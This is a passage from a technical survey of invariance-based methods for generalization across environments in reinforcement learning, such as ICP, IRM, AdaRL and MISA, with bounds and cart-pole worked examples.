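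$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\epsilon_R + \gamma\,(\epsilon_T+\epsilon_\theta)\,\frac{R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}\right]$$

The published formula omits the factor in front of the brackets, but it belongs in the bound because the same error can recur at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a maximum reward of 1, no value exceeds 100, yet the bound permits a mistake of up to 49.5 from an error of 0.01 in $\theta$ alone. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the agent knows $\theta$ very accurately.

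In experiments with simulated robots, including a walker on ground with varying friction, Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues trained on four environments and tested on four others. Their method beat a pooled baseline and several multi-task methods in the test environments. But the agent used the average $\theta$ of the training environments and did not try to identify the new one, so the advantage must have come from better training. When they instead allowed 100 steps for adaptation and added their loss to an existing adaptive method, PEARL, the gains were small in most tasks.

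### AdaRL

AdaRL lets the observations and rewards change as well as the dynamics:

$$s_{i,t} = f_i(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \theta^s, \text{noise})$$

$$o_t = g(s_t, \theta^o, \text{noise}), \qquad r_t = h(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \theta^r, \text{noise})$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is one component of the latent state, $o_t$ is the observation and $r_t$ is the reward. The functions $f_i$, $g$ and $h$ and the causal graph are the same in every environment, and only the change factors $\theta^s$, $\theta^o$ and $\theta^r$ vary.

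Huang and colleagues prove that a policy needs the reward's ancestors and any change factor that affects the reward or one of those ancestors. They call this set minimal, but it can include more than the policy needs, such as a factor that adds the same amount to the reward for every action.

The observation factor $\theta^o$ is never in the set. An agent that already knows the pole's angle gains nothing from knowing the copy's factor $k$. However, $\theta^o$ can help the agent work out the state, so AdaRL gives it to the encoder.

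The cart-pole with a noisy sensor shows how much this can help. Suppose the agent regresses its past sensor readings on the copies to estimate $1/k$, then multiplies each new copy by the result. If the angles are independent and normal and the sensor noise has a tenth of their variance, the mean squared error of its angle estimate after $n$ readings is $10\%/(n-2)$ of the angle's variance. After 20 readings, that is about 0.6%, compared with 9% for the best estimate that ignores the copy. After only three readings it is 10%, so the agent would do slightly better by ignoring the copy.

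AdaRL works as follows:

1. Collect data in each training environment with a random policy.
2. Fit the shared model and each environment's change factors together, with penalties that favour few causal links and small differences between environments.
3. Train one policy that takes the relevant state variables and change factors as inputs.
4. In a new environment, estimate the change factors from a small sample and run the policy without further training.

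In one test, the cart-pole agent received the true state, without images. It trained with gravity set to 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40, or with cart masses from 0.5 to 4.5. The scores below are averages over 30 runs:

| New environment | Pooled training | AdaRL, 20 samples | AdaRL, 50 samples | AdaRL, 10,000 samples | Trained in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity 15 | 1,099 | 1,943 | 2,218 | 2,365 | 2,486 |
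| Gravity 55 | 205 | 396 | 508 | 605 | 694 |
| Mass 1.0 | 749 | 1,962 | 2,260 | 2,415 | 2,678 |
| Mass 5.5 | 371 | 1,114 | 1,002 | 1,264 | 1,406 |

AdaRL did far better than pooled training even with 20 samples. Much of this gain comes from adapting at all, since with 50 samples PEARL, which also adapts, achieved about half to three-quarters of AdaRL's improvement over pooling. The scores are also noisy. The pooled agent's score for mass 5.5 ranged from 307 to 617 across the three sets of runs, although nothing in the agent's description suggests that the number of new samples should affect its score.

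Small samples lowered AdaRL's score more when the agent saw single images instead of the true state. At gravity 55, AdaRL scored 198 with 20 samples and 353 with 50, while an agent trained at that gravity scored 409.

### Networks of agents

*Causality Meets Locality* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to systems such as traffic and power grids, where many agents each control one part of a network. Each agent has its own factor that differs between environments, while the causal links and equations stay the same. After training, a few runs in a new environment are enough to estimate its factors and adapt the policy.

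To keep the problem manageable, an agent considers only neighbours up to $\kappa$ links away, and only those of their variables that can affect its reward within $\kappa$ steps. Influence takes time to travel, and discounting shrinks its effect on return, so the resulting error in the agent's value estimates is at most

$$\frac{2\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}$$

where $\bar r$ is the largest reward. With $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is about 2.2 times the largest reward for $\kappa=20$ and 0.27 times for $\kappa=40$.

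Liang and colleagues also prove finite-sample guarantees for finding the causal links, training the policy and the performance gap after adaptation. They assume that the training environments and the new one are independent draws from the same unknown distribution. This is plausible for a traffic controller trained on randomly chosen districts and moved to another, but less so if the new district has just had a bridge closure and no training district had one.

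Huang and colleagues make the same assumption in their generalization bound. They test AdaRL with gravity 55 and mass 5.5, which are outside the training range. Its good results there are encouraging, but the bound does little to explain them.

### When the new environment offers too little data

Defenders of invariance can reply that an agent may have to act in a new environment before it has any data from there, which MISA is intended to make possible. An encoder that ignores the copied angle is also unaffected by how the copy behaves, whereas AdaRL assumes that the new environment differs from the old ones only in the values of its change factors. If the copy starts to follow the cart's position instead of the angle, no value of $k$ will correct for the change.

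ForkWorld illustrates the lack of data. When agents first reached the fork, a classifier identified the environment from their internal activations 48% of the time, no better than chance. After agents with memory had tried one branch and returned, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time. The corridor contains no clue to the environment, so an agent's memory must have the same distribution in both environments when it first reaches the fork. By the theorem of Yamin and colleagues, no policy can then be near-optimal in both, with or without memory. The loss is small in ForkWorld because a wrong first move adds only two steps.

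The warehouse robot can't wait until it hits the shelf to learn whether the floor is wet, but it can test the floor earlier. If it brakes fully for a tenth of a second when it is 3 metres from the shelf, it slows by 0.4 m/s on the dry floor and by 0.1 m/s on the wet one. A speed sensor that measures the change to within 0.05 m/s can tell the two floors apart with that one test. Friction should then clearly stay in the state, because it changes the best action and the robot can learn it in time.

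The colour of the warehouse walls affects neither the dynamics nor the reward, so invariance to it is the better choice if the agent can recover its state without it. The copied angle is worth keeping if the sensor is noisy, the factor stays fixed and the agent has time to estimate it, but worth discarding if the copy may fail in some new way.

If friction matters but the robot can't test it in advance, neither approach gives the best action on both floors. Assuming an average deceleration of 2.5 m/s² would be dangerous, because the robot would start braking 0.8 metres from the shelf and, on the wet floor, hit it at about 1.5 m/s. A designer who mainly wants to avoid collisions should make the robot brake at 2 metres everywhere and accept that on dry concrete it will stop 1.5 metres short and have to creep forward.

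## How many training environments are needed

For problems of the same size, published answers range from two environments to more than a thousand, mainly because they assume different things about what changes between environments. Most also assume unlimited data from each environment, so only the number and kind of environments matter.

### Finding causes with ICP

ICP identifies no predictors from a single environment. Peters and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, adding environments never removes predictors from the set ICP returns and may add some. They also give several conditions under which ICP returns every parent of the target. All of these assume linear equations, normal noise in the baseline environment, no causal cycles, no hidden variables and no intervention on the target.

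One condition requires a baseline environment and a separate intervention on each of the $p$ predictors, which makes $p+1$ environments. The five variables of the cart-pole would need six. An intervention can fix the predictor at some value, or change the mean or variance of its noise. If it fixes the predictor, the value must differ from the predictor's usual average. Peters and colleagues show why with an example in which

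$$X_2 = -X_1 + \eta, \qquad Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$$

and $X_1$ and $\eta$ have the same distribution with mean zero. In the baseline environment $Y = \eta + \varepsilon$, because the two parents partly cancel. Fixing $X_1$ at zero changes nothing about $Y$, and fixing $X_2$ at zero gives $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, which has the same distribution as before. All $p+1=3$ environments are present, but $Y$ looks the same in each, so the empty set passes and ICP returns nothing.

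Two environments are enough if the second changes the noise in all predictors at once, multiplying or shifting each by its own random amount. An experimenter could approximate this by drawing the cart-pole's starting position, angle and velocities from wider distributions in the second environment.

Zhang and colleagues prove that linear MISA's causal variables are identifiable if the training environments meet one of these conditions for each ancestor of the reward. Different starting states can provide the required changes without violating their Theorem 1's assumption that no environment intervenes on an ancestor.

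Two environments can also be enough if only one parent changes, as long as it is the "youngest" parent, meaning the one that causes none of the other parents. By Theorem 3 of Peters and colleagues, intervening on the youngest parent identifies all the parents if every other parent is a direct cause of it, except for special coefficients that produce exact cancellations.

For example, let $X_2 = X_1 + \nu$ and $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, where $X_1$, $\nu$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent with variance 1. The youngest parent is $X_2$. Suppose the second environment triples the variance of $\nu$:

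- With no predictors, the variance of $Y$ rises from 6 to 8, so the empty set fails.
- With $X_1$ alone, the slope stays at 2 but the error variance rises from 2 to 4.
- With $X_2$ alone, the slope falls from 1.5 to 1.25.
- With both predictors, nothing changes.

Only the full set passes, so ICP returns both parents. If the second environment instead triples the variance of $X_1$, then $X_1$ alone also passes, with a slope of 2 and an error variance of 2 in both environments. ICP then returns only $X_1$. Both cases have two environments, but ICP identifies both parents only in the first.

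An experimenter can also create environments by dividing one data set. Random halves don't help, since they have the same distribution. Peters and colleagues show that dividing the data by some variable keeps ICP's guarantee against false causes, as long as the target doesn't affect that variable. An agent's data could be divided by starting angle, for instance, but not by the episode's return, because the reward affects the return.

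### Linear IRM and the number of spurious dimensions

IRM can work on observations that mix relevant and spurious variables together, but its guarantee usually requires more environments. The original theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues concerns observations of $d$ numbers that are linear mixtures of hidden variables. Let $r$ be the rank of the encoder, meaning the number of independent combinations it keeps. A predictor that is invariant across the training environments is then invariant everywhere if the number of training environments is more than

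$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

and they lie in "linear general position", which roughly means that each environment adds a new constraint.

In the cart-pole with a copied angle, $d=5$ and the ideal encoder has $r=4$. The formula gives 2.25, so three environments are enough. If the encoder kept only one combination ($r=1$), the formula would give 9. A higher-rank encoder needs fewer environments because it discards less and so has fewer ways to appear invariant by accident.

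Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. For one set of simulations, with ten causal and ten non-causal variables, the formula gives 12 environments. They trained on only three, yet IRM estimated the causal weights more accurately than pooled training or ICP did. They suspect that in many problems, two environments share a best predictor only if the encoder has found the causal variables.

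*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, points out a gap in the theorem: nothing in IRM's objective controls the rank of the encoder that training finds. Their own analysis removes the rank from the condition and gives an exact threshold for a classification problem. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$. Given the label, the relevant features $z_c$ and the spurious features $z_s$ are independent and normal:

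$$z_c \sim N(y\mu_c,\, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_s \sim N(y\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment $e$. The learner sees a mixture of all the features, from which it could in principle recover each one. For an agent, the label might indicate which of two actions is better.

Let $d_s$ be the number of spurious dimensions. If the mixture and the encoder are linear, then under mild conditions IRM's best solution ignores the spurious features if and only if there are more than $d_s$ training environments. The earlier chain example fits this pattern, although it is a regression problem, because it had one spurious variable and two environments were enough.

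#### Why a spurious solution survives

Suppose there is one relevant feature, with mean $y$ and variance 1 in every environment, and two spurious features, also with variance 1. Their means are $y$ and $2y$ in the first environment and $2y$ and $y$ in the second. The best weight for each spurious feature changes between environments, so these two environments seem to be enough for IRM to exclude the spurious features.

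But the sum of the two spurious features has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both environments. An encoder that outputs the relevant feature and this sum satisfies IRM's constraint, because the best weights on its outputs are 2 and 3 in both environments. This predictor is right 99% of the time in training, compared with 84% for the relevant feature alone, so IRM selects it. If both spurious correlations later reverse, its accuracy falls to 7%. Ordinary pooled training with a linear classifier learns the same predictor.

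A third environment in which both spurious features have mean $y$ would show that their sum is spurious, because its mean there would be $2y$ instead of $3y$. No other combination of the spurious features would be invariant across all three environments. But a third environment in which both have mean $1.5y$ would not help, because the sum would still have mean $3y$. Nor would a hundred more environments in which the two features' means add up to $3y$.

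The general argument counts equations. A combination of spurious features with weights $u$ has the same best final weight in every environment if

$$u \cdot \mu_e = m\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every } e$$

where $m$ is some constant. Each environment contributes one equation, and there are $d_s+1$ unknowns: the weights in $u$ and the constant $m$. With $d_s$ environments or fewer, there is always a nonzero solution. With one more, there is usually none.

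Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that below the threshold a predictor can satisfy the constraint using only spurious features. Such a predictor can beat the best invariant predictor in training if the spurious correlations are strong enough. In the example, a predictor that uses only the sum is right 98% of the time. The same threshold applies to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in error between environments. An image can have thousands of nuisance dimensions, so few designers could supply enough environments.

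### Neural encoders need coverage

With a nonlinear encoder, exceeding a threshold number of training environments no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct an encoder that outputs only the relevant features when the spurious features are close to their typical values in some training environment, and outputs all features otherwise. The final predictor is the one that pooled training would choose.

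This encoder is almost impossible to distinguish from the correct one in training. With 1,000 spurious dimensions, by their bound, it differs from the ideal predictor on fewer than one training sample in 30 trillion, so IRM's penalty is also tiny. But suppose there are ten training environments, and every spurious feature's mean in the test environment is at least 4.2 standard deviations from its mean in each training environment. By the same bound, the predictor then behaves like one trained on pooled data for more than 99.9% of test observations. If the test environment also reverses strong enough correlations, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

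The noiseless cart-pole has the same problem in a simpler form. An earlier example gave an estimate of the angle that was exactly right for copy factors of 1 and 2 but wrong for 3. A third training environment with a factor of 4 rules out that estimate, but not

$$\hat\theta = \theta + 0.01\,(c-\theta)(c-2\theta)(c-4\theta)$$

which is exactly right in all three. At a factor of 3, it turns a lean of 5 degrees into 2.5. Each further factor in training only adds another bracket, so no finite number of factors rules out every wrong estimate.

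Both examples prove that bad solutions exist, but they don't show that training finds them. The wrong rule becomes more complicated with each new environment, so a network that tends to learn simple rules may well find the right one first. No theorem here establishes how many environments this takes. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that an IRM solution is reliable only if the training environments roughly cover the possible test environments, and that pooled training should then work just as well.

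### Algorithms that need fewer environments

For linear problems, other algorithms can use fewer environments than IRM because they use more of the information in each one. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, present two for the data model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The first, ISR-Mean, works in three steps:

1. Compute the average observation with a positive label in each environment.
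2. Find the directions in which these averages do not vary between environments.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on those directions only.

ISR-Mean still needs $d_s+1$ environments, because the averages from $n$ environments differ along at most $n-1$ directions. Its advantage over IRM is that it has no non-convex objective on which training can get stuck.

The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, needs only two environments because it uses covariances. The relevant features contribute the same covariance in both environments, so subtracting one covariance matrix from the other leaves only the spurious part. In the example with two spurious features, suppose each has variance 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. For the unmixed features, the difference would be 0 for the relevant feature and 1 for each spurious feature, so one subtraction identifies both spurious features.

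This works because the model gives all spurious features the same variance, so their variances change together. If the variance of only one changed, the algorithm would miss the others. Wang, Si and colleagues also applied their algorithms to features from networks trained on three real image and text data sets, and worst-case accuracy improved. Those data don't follow the linear model, so the results don't confirm that two environments suffice for such data.

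A later extension, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), uses the $k$ averages that each environment provides in a problem with $k$ classes, so it needs about $d_s/k+1$ environments. For regression, it again needs $d_s+1$.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, drop the assumption that all spurious features have one common variance. They allow spurious covariances of any form, provided that each environment adds its own random disturbance. In each round, their algorithm takes a new small group of environments and keeps the largest set of directions whose covariances, given the label, match across the group. Spurious directions that match by coincidence in one group are unlikely to match again in the next. Each round removes a constant fraction of the spurious dimensions, so the number of environments needed grows only with $\log d_s$. Chen and colleagues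 prove that, under the same assumptions, both IRM and pooled training can still fail with $d_s$ environments or fewer.

The differences are large when there are many spurious dimensions. The last column of the table assumes 10 relevant and 990 spurious dimensions:

| Method | What must change between environments | Environments needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICP | each predictor separately | $p+1$ | 1,001 |
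| ICP | the noise in all predictors at once | 2 | 2 |
| ICP | the youngest parent, if all other parents cause it | 2 | 2 |
| Linear IRM, original theorem | enough to give linear general position | more than $d-r+d/r$ | 1,091 |
| Linear IRM, exact threshold | the spurious means, in independent directions | $d_s+1$ | 991 |
| ISR-Mean | the spurious means, in independent directions | $d_s+1$ | 991 |
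| ISR for $k$ classes | the class means of the spurious features | about $d_s/k+1$ | 100 for ten classes |
| Iterative feature matching | the spurious covariances, at random | proportional to $\log d_s$ | depends on an unstated constant |
| ISR-Cov | the common variance of the spurious features | 2 | 2 |

The ISR algorithms and iterative feature matching are hard to apply to agents because they assume that, for a given label, the relevant features have the same distribution in every environment. If an agent balances a pole better in one room than in another, the pole's angle is distributed differently in the two rooms, even among states where the label, the better direction to push, is the same. The algorithms could therefore discard the angle, as MISA's classifier can.

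### Whether total samples can replace environments

Zhang and colleagues argue that the number of environments matters less in a block MDP than in general multi-task learning. Earlier guarantees for multi-task learning depended on the number of tasks, which is usually small. They say their guarantee depends instead on the total number of samples from all environments.

The argument starts from their Theorem 3. Let $Q^\pi(x,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ after observation $x$ and then following policy $\pi$, and let $\bar Q^\pi$ be the value that the learned model predicts. If the policy's value changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the code changes, then

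$$\big|Q^\pi(x,a) - \bar Q^\pi(\phi(x),a)\big| \;\le\; \frac{J_R^\infty + \gamma L J_D^\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $J_R^\infty$ and $J_D^\infty$ are the suprema of the reward model's error and the dynamics model's error over all observations and actions. Zhang and colleagues treat the two errors as a regression problem and cite bounds for neural networks that shrink with the square root of the total number of samples.

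But standard regression bounds control the average error on data like the training data, not the largest error anywhere. Even within the training environments, the largest error can be much larger than the average. Suppose the dynamics model is perfect and the reward model is wrong by 1 on one observation in a thousand and right on all the others. The average error is 0.001, but the largest is 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the theorem gives a bound of 100, whereas using the average error in its place would give 0.1.

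The difference matters more in a new environment, because the supremum includes observations that no training environment can produce. The false angle estimates for the cart-pole have no error on any training sample, however many there are, but are wrong when the factor is 3. Theorem 3 is sound, but the number of samples doesn't bound the quantities in it.

A different theorem in the same paper describes the dependence on the new environment better. It bounds the model's average error there by

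$$\delta + 2L\,W$$

where $\delta$ is the largest error in the training environment, $L$ now measures how sensitive the dynamics are to the code, and $W$ is the distance between the distributions of codes in the two environments. More samples can't make $W$ smaller if the new environment produces different codes. The theorem also assumes that the encoder already groups observations correctly, which is what the training environments are supposed to teach it.

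If training environments are drawn at random from a population, using more of them makes the agent less likely to miss a condition it needs to train with. Suppose 5% of rooms have a kind of lighting in which the agent fails unless it has trained with it. The probability that no training room has this lighting is 60% with ten rooms and 0.6% with a hundred. Collecting a million more samples from the same ten rooms leaves that probability at 60%.

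*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) gives a bound for an agent that trains from some starting states and is tested from others. The bound weights the error in each state by how often the agent would visit that state during the test, so a large error in a rarely visited state has little effect. Part of the bound comes from differences between the training and test tasks, and unlimited training data would not remove it.

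Their analysis doesn't count environments, but it does give a reason to discard nuisance features. If visit frequencies are drawn uniformly at random, one term in the bound is

$$\frac{K-1}{T+K-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of groups into which the agent sorts its experience and $T$ is the number of training steps. The term reflects groups that the agent meets in the test but never saw in training. With 1,000 steps, it is about 0.01 for 10 groups and 0.5 for 1,000 groups. An encoder that correctly ignores the wall's colour has fewer groups to visit, so the same training covers more of them.

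Total samples can be the right measure when the environments differ in a useful way. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives a lower bound on the probability that a Bayesian method assigns to the correct set of invariant features after seeing $n$ samples from each of $N$ environments:

$$\frac{1}{1 + R\,e^{-\kappa\, n N \mu_{\min}}}$$

$R$ and $\kappa$ are constants. A set's discrepancy measures how far its predictions are from invariant, and $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest discrepancy of any wrong set. Doubling $n$ has the same effect as doubling $N$, as long as $\mu_{\min}$ stays the same. If some wrong set's predictions are perfectly invariant across the environments, $\mu_{\min}$ is zero and increasing $n$ or $N$ doesn't help.

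### What studies of generated levels measure

Experiments suggest that agents trained with standard methods need far more than two environments. According to Zhang and colleagues, two 2018 studies, one by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues and the other by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, found that such agents needed many thousands of environments before they succeeded in new ones. The environments in such studies are typically computer-generated game levels. Because the figure is based on the agents and training methods of 2018, it is a poor guide to what a current agent needs.

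The theorems about invariance cover only the number of environments needed to separate relevant features from spurious ones. An agent also needs many of its training levels to learn how to act, because a new level usually has a new layout as well as a new appearance, and so contains latent states the agent has never seen. Discarding the background wouldn't reduce the number of levels needed for this.

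A level generator varies many things at random, many of them irrelevant, and pooled training doesn't use the level labels. In contrast, the ICP results with two environments rely on changes that happen to affect the right variables. A few well-chosen environments can therefore be enough to identify the relevant variables, even if the agent needs thousands of levels to learn how to act on them.

### Which variables have to differ

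Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, separates two requirements that researchers often combine as "diversity". The environments must make every set of variables that omits a parent of the target fail the invariance test, and they must do the same for every set that includes one of the target's effects. The sets that pass are then exactly those that contain all the parents and none of the effects.

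When the target is an agent's reward, only the first requirement matters, because the observation comes before the reward. The environments must therefore change the parents' distribution, and changing the nuisance feature alone is not enough, as in the cart-pole.

However, changing the nuisance feature as well can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In the earlier worked example, both the variance of the cause $x$ and the nuisance feature's factor $c$ changed, and the slope of the reward on the nuisance feature fell from 0.99 to 0.50. With about 110 samples per environment, that difference is five standard errors. If $c$ stays at 1 and only the variance of $x$ changes, the slope moves from 0.990 to 0.998, and a difference of five standard errors requires about 570,000 samples per environment. Both designs use two environments and identify $x$ with unlimited data.

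Patel makes the size of such differences an explicit condition. ICP-style recovery works if every wrong set deviates from invariance by more than the estimation error, which depends on the sample size of the smallest environment. Adding an environment with little data can therefore weaken the guarantee. At the same minimum sample size, the theorem requires a deviation about 4.5 times as large for five environments as for two, although the measured deviation may also grow because it is summed over environments.

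Patel ran simulations with a thousand candidate variables and four true causes, keeping the number of environments at five and changing only how strongly they disturbed the parents. The overlap between the variables found and the true causes, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.41 when the requirement on parents held, 0.15 when it held weakly and 0.03 when it failed. The last figure is so low mostly because the method returned no variables, rather than wrong ones. Each condition had only a few runs, but the drop is large.

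Stronger changes are not always better. If a target responds to its causes only within a certain range, a large shift in one cause can move the target into a region where the other causes no longer affect it. For example, if every episode in one environment starts with the pole already fallen and the reward is zero until the episode ends, data from that environment cannot show how velocity affects reward. Large differences also leave little overlap between environments, which can make the invariance test give wrong results. Of the tests Patel tried on such data, one rejected the true parents in about half of all cases and another in nearly all, although their nominal error rate was 5%. The test Patel adopted rejected them in 6% to 9%.

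Adding training environments doesn't help an agent learn that a variable is irrelevant if the variable has the same value in all of them. For example, if every training room has the same lamp, the agent can't learn that the lamp is irrelevant, even from a thousand rooms with different wallpaper. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a representation that keeps such a variable satisfies the definition of a model-irrelevance abstraction throughout training, but can fail once the variable changes.

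The best set of cart-pole environments depends on the method. For linear MISA, two environments with different starting states and different copy factors may be enough. A neural encoder that receives the copy directly needs many copy factors spread over the range that will occur in use, whether it is trained with an invariance penalty or on pooled data.

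## Whether invariance tells causes from correlates

The direct causes of a target predict it in the same way in every environment that does not change the target's own mechanism. But a feature can also predict reward identically in every training environment without causing it, so a method that selects invariant features may keep a correlate. It may also drop a real cause if the environments differ in how reward is produced.

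### Correlates that pass every test

Zhang and colleagues show how a correlate can survive, using an example in which one variable is constant throughout training. Suppose every training room has a lamp of brightness 1, and the encoder keeps the brightness along with the reward's ancestors. Observations that the encoder groups together have the same expected reward, and the next brightness is always 1. The encoder therefore gives a model-irrelevance abstraction across all the training environments. In a new room, the brightness becomes 1 plus random noise. An observation with brightness 1 always led to another with brightness 1 in training, but almost never does in the new room, so the group no longer determines the probabilities of the next group.

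A predictor that uses such a variable can make large errors. Suppose the true reward is 2 regardless of brightness, and a linear model predicts it as $b_0 + b_1 \times \text{brightness}$. Brightness is always 1 during training, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit the data. Gradient descent from zero sets both to 1, because the constant and the brightness are identical inputs. If the lamp goes out, brightness drops to 0 and the model predicts a reward of 1 instead of 2.

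MISA's classifier can't remove the brightness because brightness contains no information about the environment. A preference for small representations can remove it, since dropping it doesn't reduce accuracy. ICP also drops it, because the true causes pass the invariance test without it.

A copied sensor reading is harder to exclude. If the angle sensor is perfect and the copy's factor $k$ is 1 in every training environment, the angle and the copy are interchangeable, and a preference for small representations doesn't determine which to keep. A linear model that gives each of them half the weight is exactly right in training, but in a new environment with $k=3$ it turns a lean of 5 degrees into 10. ICP returns only the variables shared by every set it accepts. It accepts the angle alone and also the copy alone, so it returns nothing, excluding the cause along with the correlate.

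A variable that identifies the environment, such as a room number, has a similar effect. In the general form of ICP's hypothesis, Peters and colleagues compare the target's distribution between environments only at predictor values that occur in both. No room number occurs in two rooms, so the set containing only the room number passes without any comparison. Its intersection with the set of true causes is empty, so ICP again returns no variables.

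### A cause that ICP drops

ICP can lose a cause even when the nuisance feature behaves very differently in the two environments. In the earlier two-variable example, the reward was $R = x + \varepsilon$ and the nuisance feature was $n = cx + \nu$. Both $c$ and the variance of $x$ changed between environments, and ICP correctly returned $x$. Now let $c$ change from 1 to 2 as before, but fix the variance of $x$ at 1:

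| Predictors | Slope, environment 1 | Slope, environment 2 | Error variance, environment 1 | Error variance, environment 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 2 | 2 | passes |
| $n$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.010 | 1.002 | fails |
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | passes |
| $x$ and $n$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | passes |

The empty set now passes the invariance test because the reward has the same distribution in both environments. The intersection of the accepted sets is therefore empty, so ICP selects no features.

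A rule that selected the most accurate accepted set, much as Saengkyongam and colleagues do for policies, would select $x$ here, because $x$ has half the error of the empty set. But that rule would lack ICP's protection against false causes. If the test wrongly accepted $\{n\}$, the rule could easily select it, because its error is within about 1% of the error for $x$.

### Changing the causes but not their mechanisms

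Zhang and colleagues adopt the conditions under which ICP finds every cause, which require changes to the predictors, but they also forbid interventions on the reward's ancestors. Taken literally, these requirements contradict each other. For example, adding noise to the pole's angular velocity would help ICP but also change the transition probabilities. In their test of linear MISA, they vary the noise in all three variables across the training environments, including the two variables that the method is supposed to keep.

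Differences in either the starting states or the agent's behaviour can satisfy both requirements. Neither paper derives this, so the following calculation is an inference from the two.

Take the simplified cart-pole, in which the next angle is the current angle plus the angular velocity plus noise. Let the noise have variance 0.1, and ignore noise in the velocity. Every episode starts with the pole upright and at rest, and the agent pushes at random. The pushes have variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. After two pushes, ICP tries to predict the next angle:

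| Predictors | Slope, environment 1 | Slope, environment 2 | Error variance, environment 1 | Error variance, environment 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 5.3 | 20.3 | fails |
| angle | 1.83 | 1.95 | 1.27 | 4.29 | fails |
| velocity | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | fails |
| both | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | passes |

ICP returns both causes, although the equations for the angle and velocity are the same in both environments. Only the agent's behaviour differs.

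Varying the agent's behaviour between environments has a side effect when the target is the next velocity, which depends on the current push. If the push is not among the predictors, it acts as extra noise whose variance differs between environments, and ICP rejects every set of predictors. Linear MISA as published uses only the observed variables as predictors, so a designer who varies the agent's behaviour should add the action to the predictors.

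Changing the starting states between environments also works, but it matters which variables change. Suppose ICP uses only the first step of each episode, the starting angle and velocity are independent with variance 1, and the second environment raises only the velocity's variance. The velocity alone then passes the invariance test, with an error variance of 1.1 in both environments, so ICP misses the angle. If the starting angle's variance also changes, ICP finds both.

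Actions can take the place of environments. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, study an encoder that learns by predicting its own next code from the current code and the action. They prove that it can recover each latent variable separately if the actions change the transition mechanisms in enough different ways. The recovered variables may be in a different order, and each may be a reversible, possibly nonlinear, function of the original. For $d$ latent variables, the condition requires $2d+1$ suitable actions, so the cart-pole's four latent variables would require nine.

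The condition is demanding because, if the noise is normally distributed, the actions must change its variance as well as the average next state. In the cart-pole, a push changes the average next velocity but not the variance of the noise, so the condition fails no matter how many different pushes the agent tries.

### Why practical IRM can miss the invariant predictor

Even the right environments may not help if the training objective enforces too weak a form of invariance. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show this in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* with an example that has two input bits. The label $Y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first bit, $X_1$, equals the label except that it has the wrong sign with probability 0.1 in every environment. The second bit, $X_2$, has the wrong sign with probability $\beta$, which is 0.2 in one training environment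 and 0.25 in the other. The example simplifies a test by Arjovsky and colleagues in which a network classifies handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue.

Kamath and colleagues prove that any two different values of $\beta$ are enough to determine the invariant predictors. There are only two, one that always predicts zero and one that predicts $0.8X_1$. Full IRM selects $0.8X_1$ because it is more accurate.

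IRMv1 only checks whether rescaling the prediction would reduce the error. Suppose the prediction has the sign of $X_1$ and a size of $p$ when the two bits agree and $q$ when they disagree. For squared error, the penalty is zero in an environment when

$$0.9p^2 + 0.1q^2 - 0.9p + 0.1q + \beta\,\big[0.8(q^2-p^2) + p - q\big] = 0$$

This equation is linear in $\beta$, so a solution that works for two values of $\beta$ works for all of them, and adding more environments can't rule it out. The equation has four solutions: $p=q=0$, $p=q=0.8$, and two more in which one of the sizes is about 0.956 and the other about 0.294. The last two depend on $X_2$ but satisfy IRMv1's test in every environment.

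With a large enough penalty, IRMv1 chooses the solution with the lowest training error, which is $p=0.956$ and $q=0.294$. The table gives half the mean squared error, including in a test environment where $X_2$ is usually wrong:

| Predictor | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.25$ | $\beta=0.9$ (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM, $0.8X_1$ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

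IRMv1 does worse than pooled training in the test because it depends more heavily on $X_2$. It passes its own check because two errors cancel. With $\beta=0.2$, the average label when both bits are 1 is 0.946, slightly below the prediction of 0.956. When $X_1$ is 1 and $X_2$ is $-1$, the average is 0.385, well above the prediction of 0.294. Scaling up all the predictions would improve the second case and worsen the first by the same amount. If the final predictor could adjust each output separately, it would make different corrections in different environments, so this solution does not satisfy full IRM's condition.

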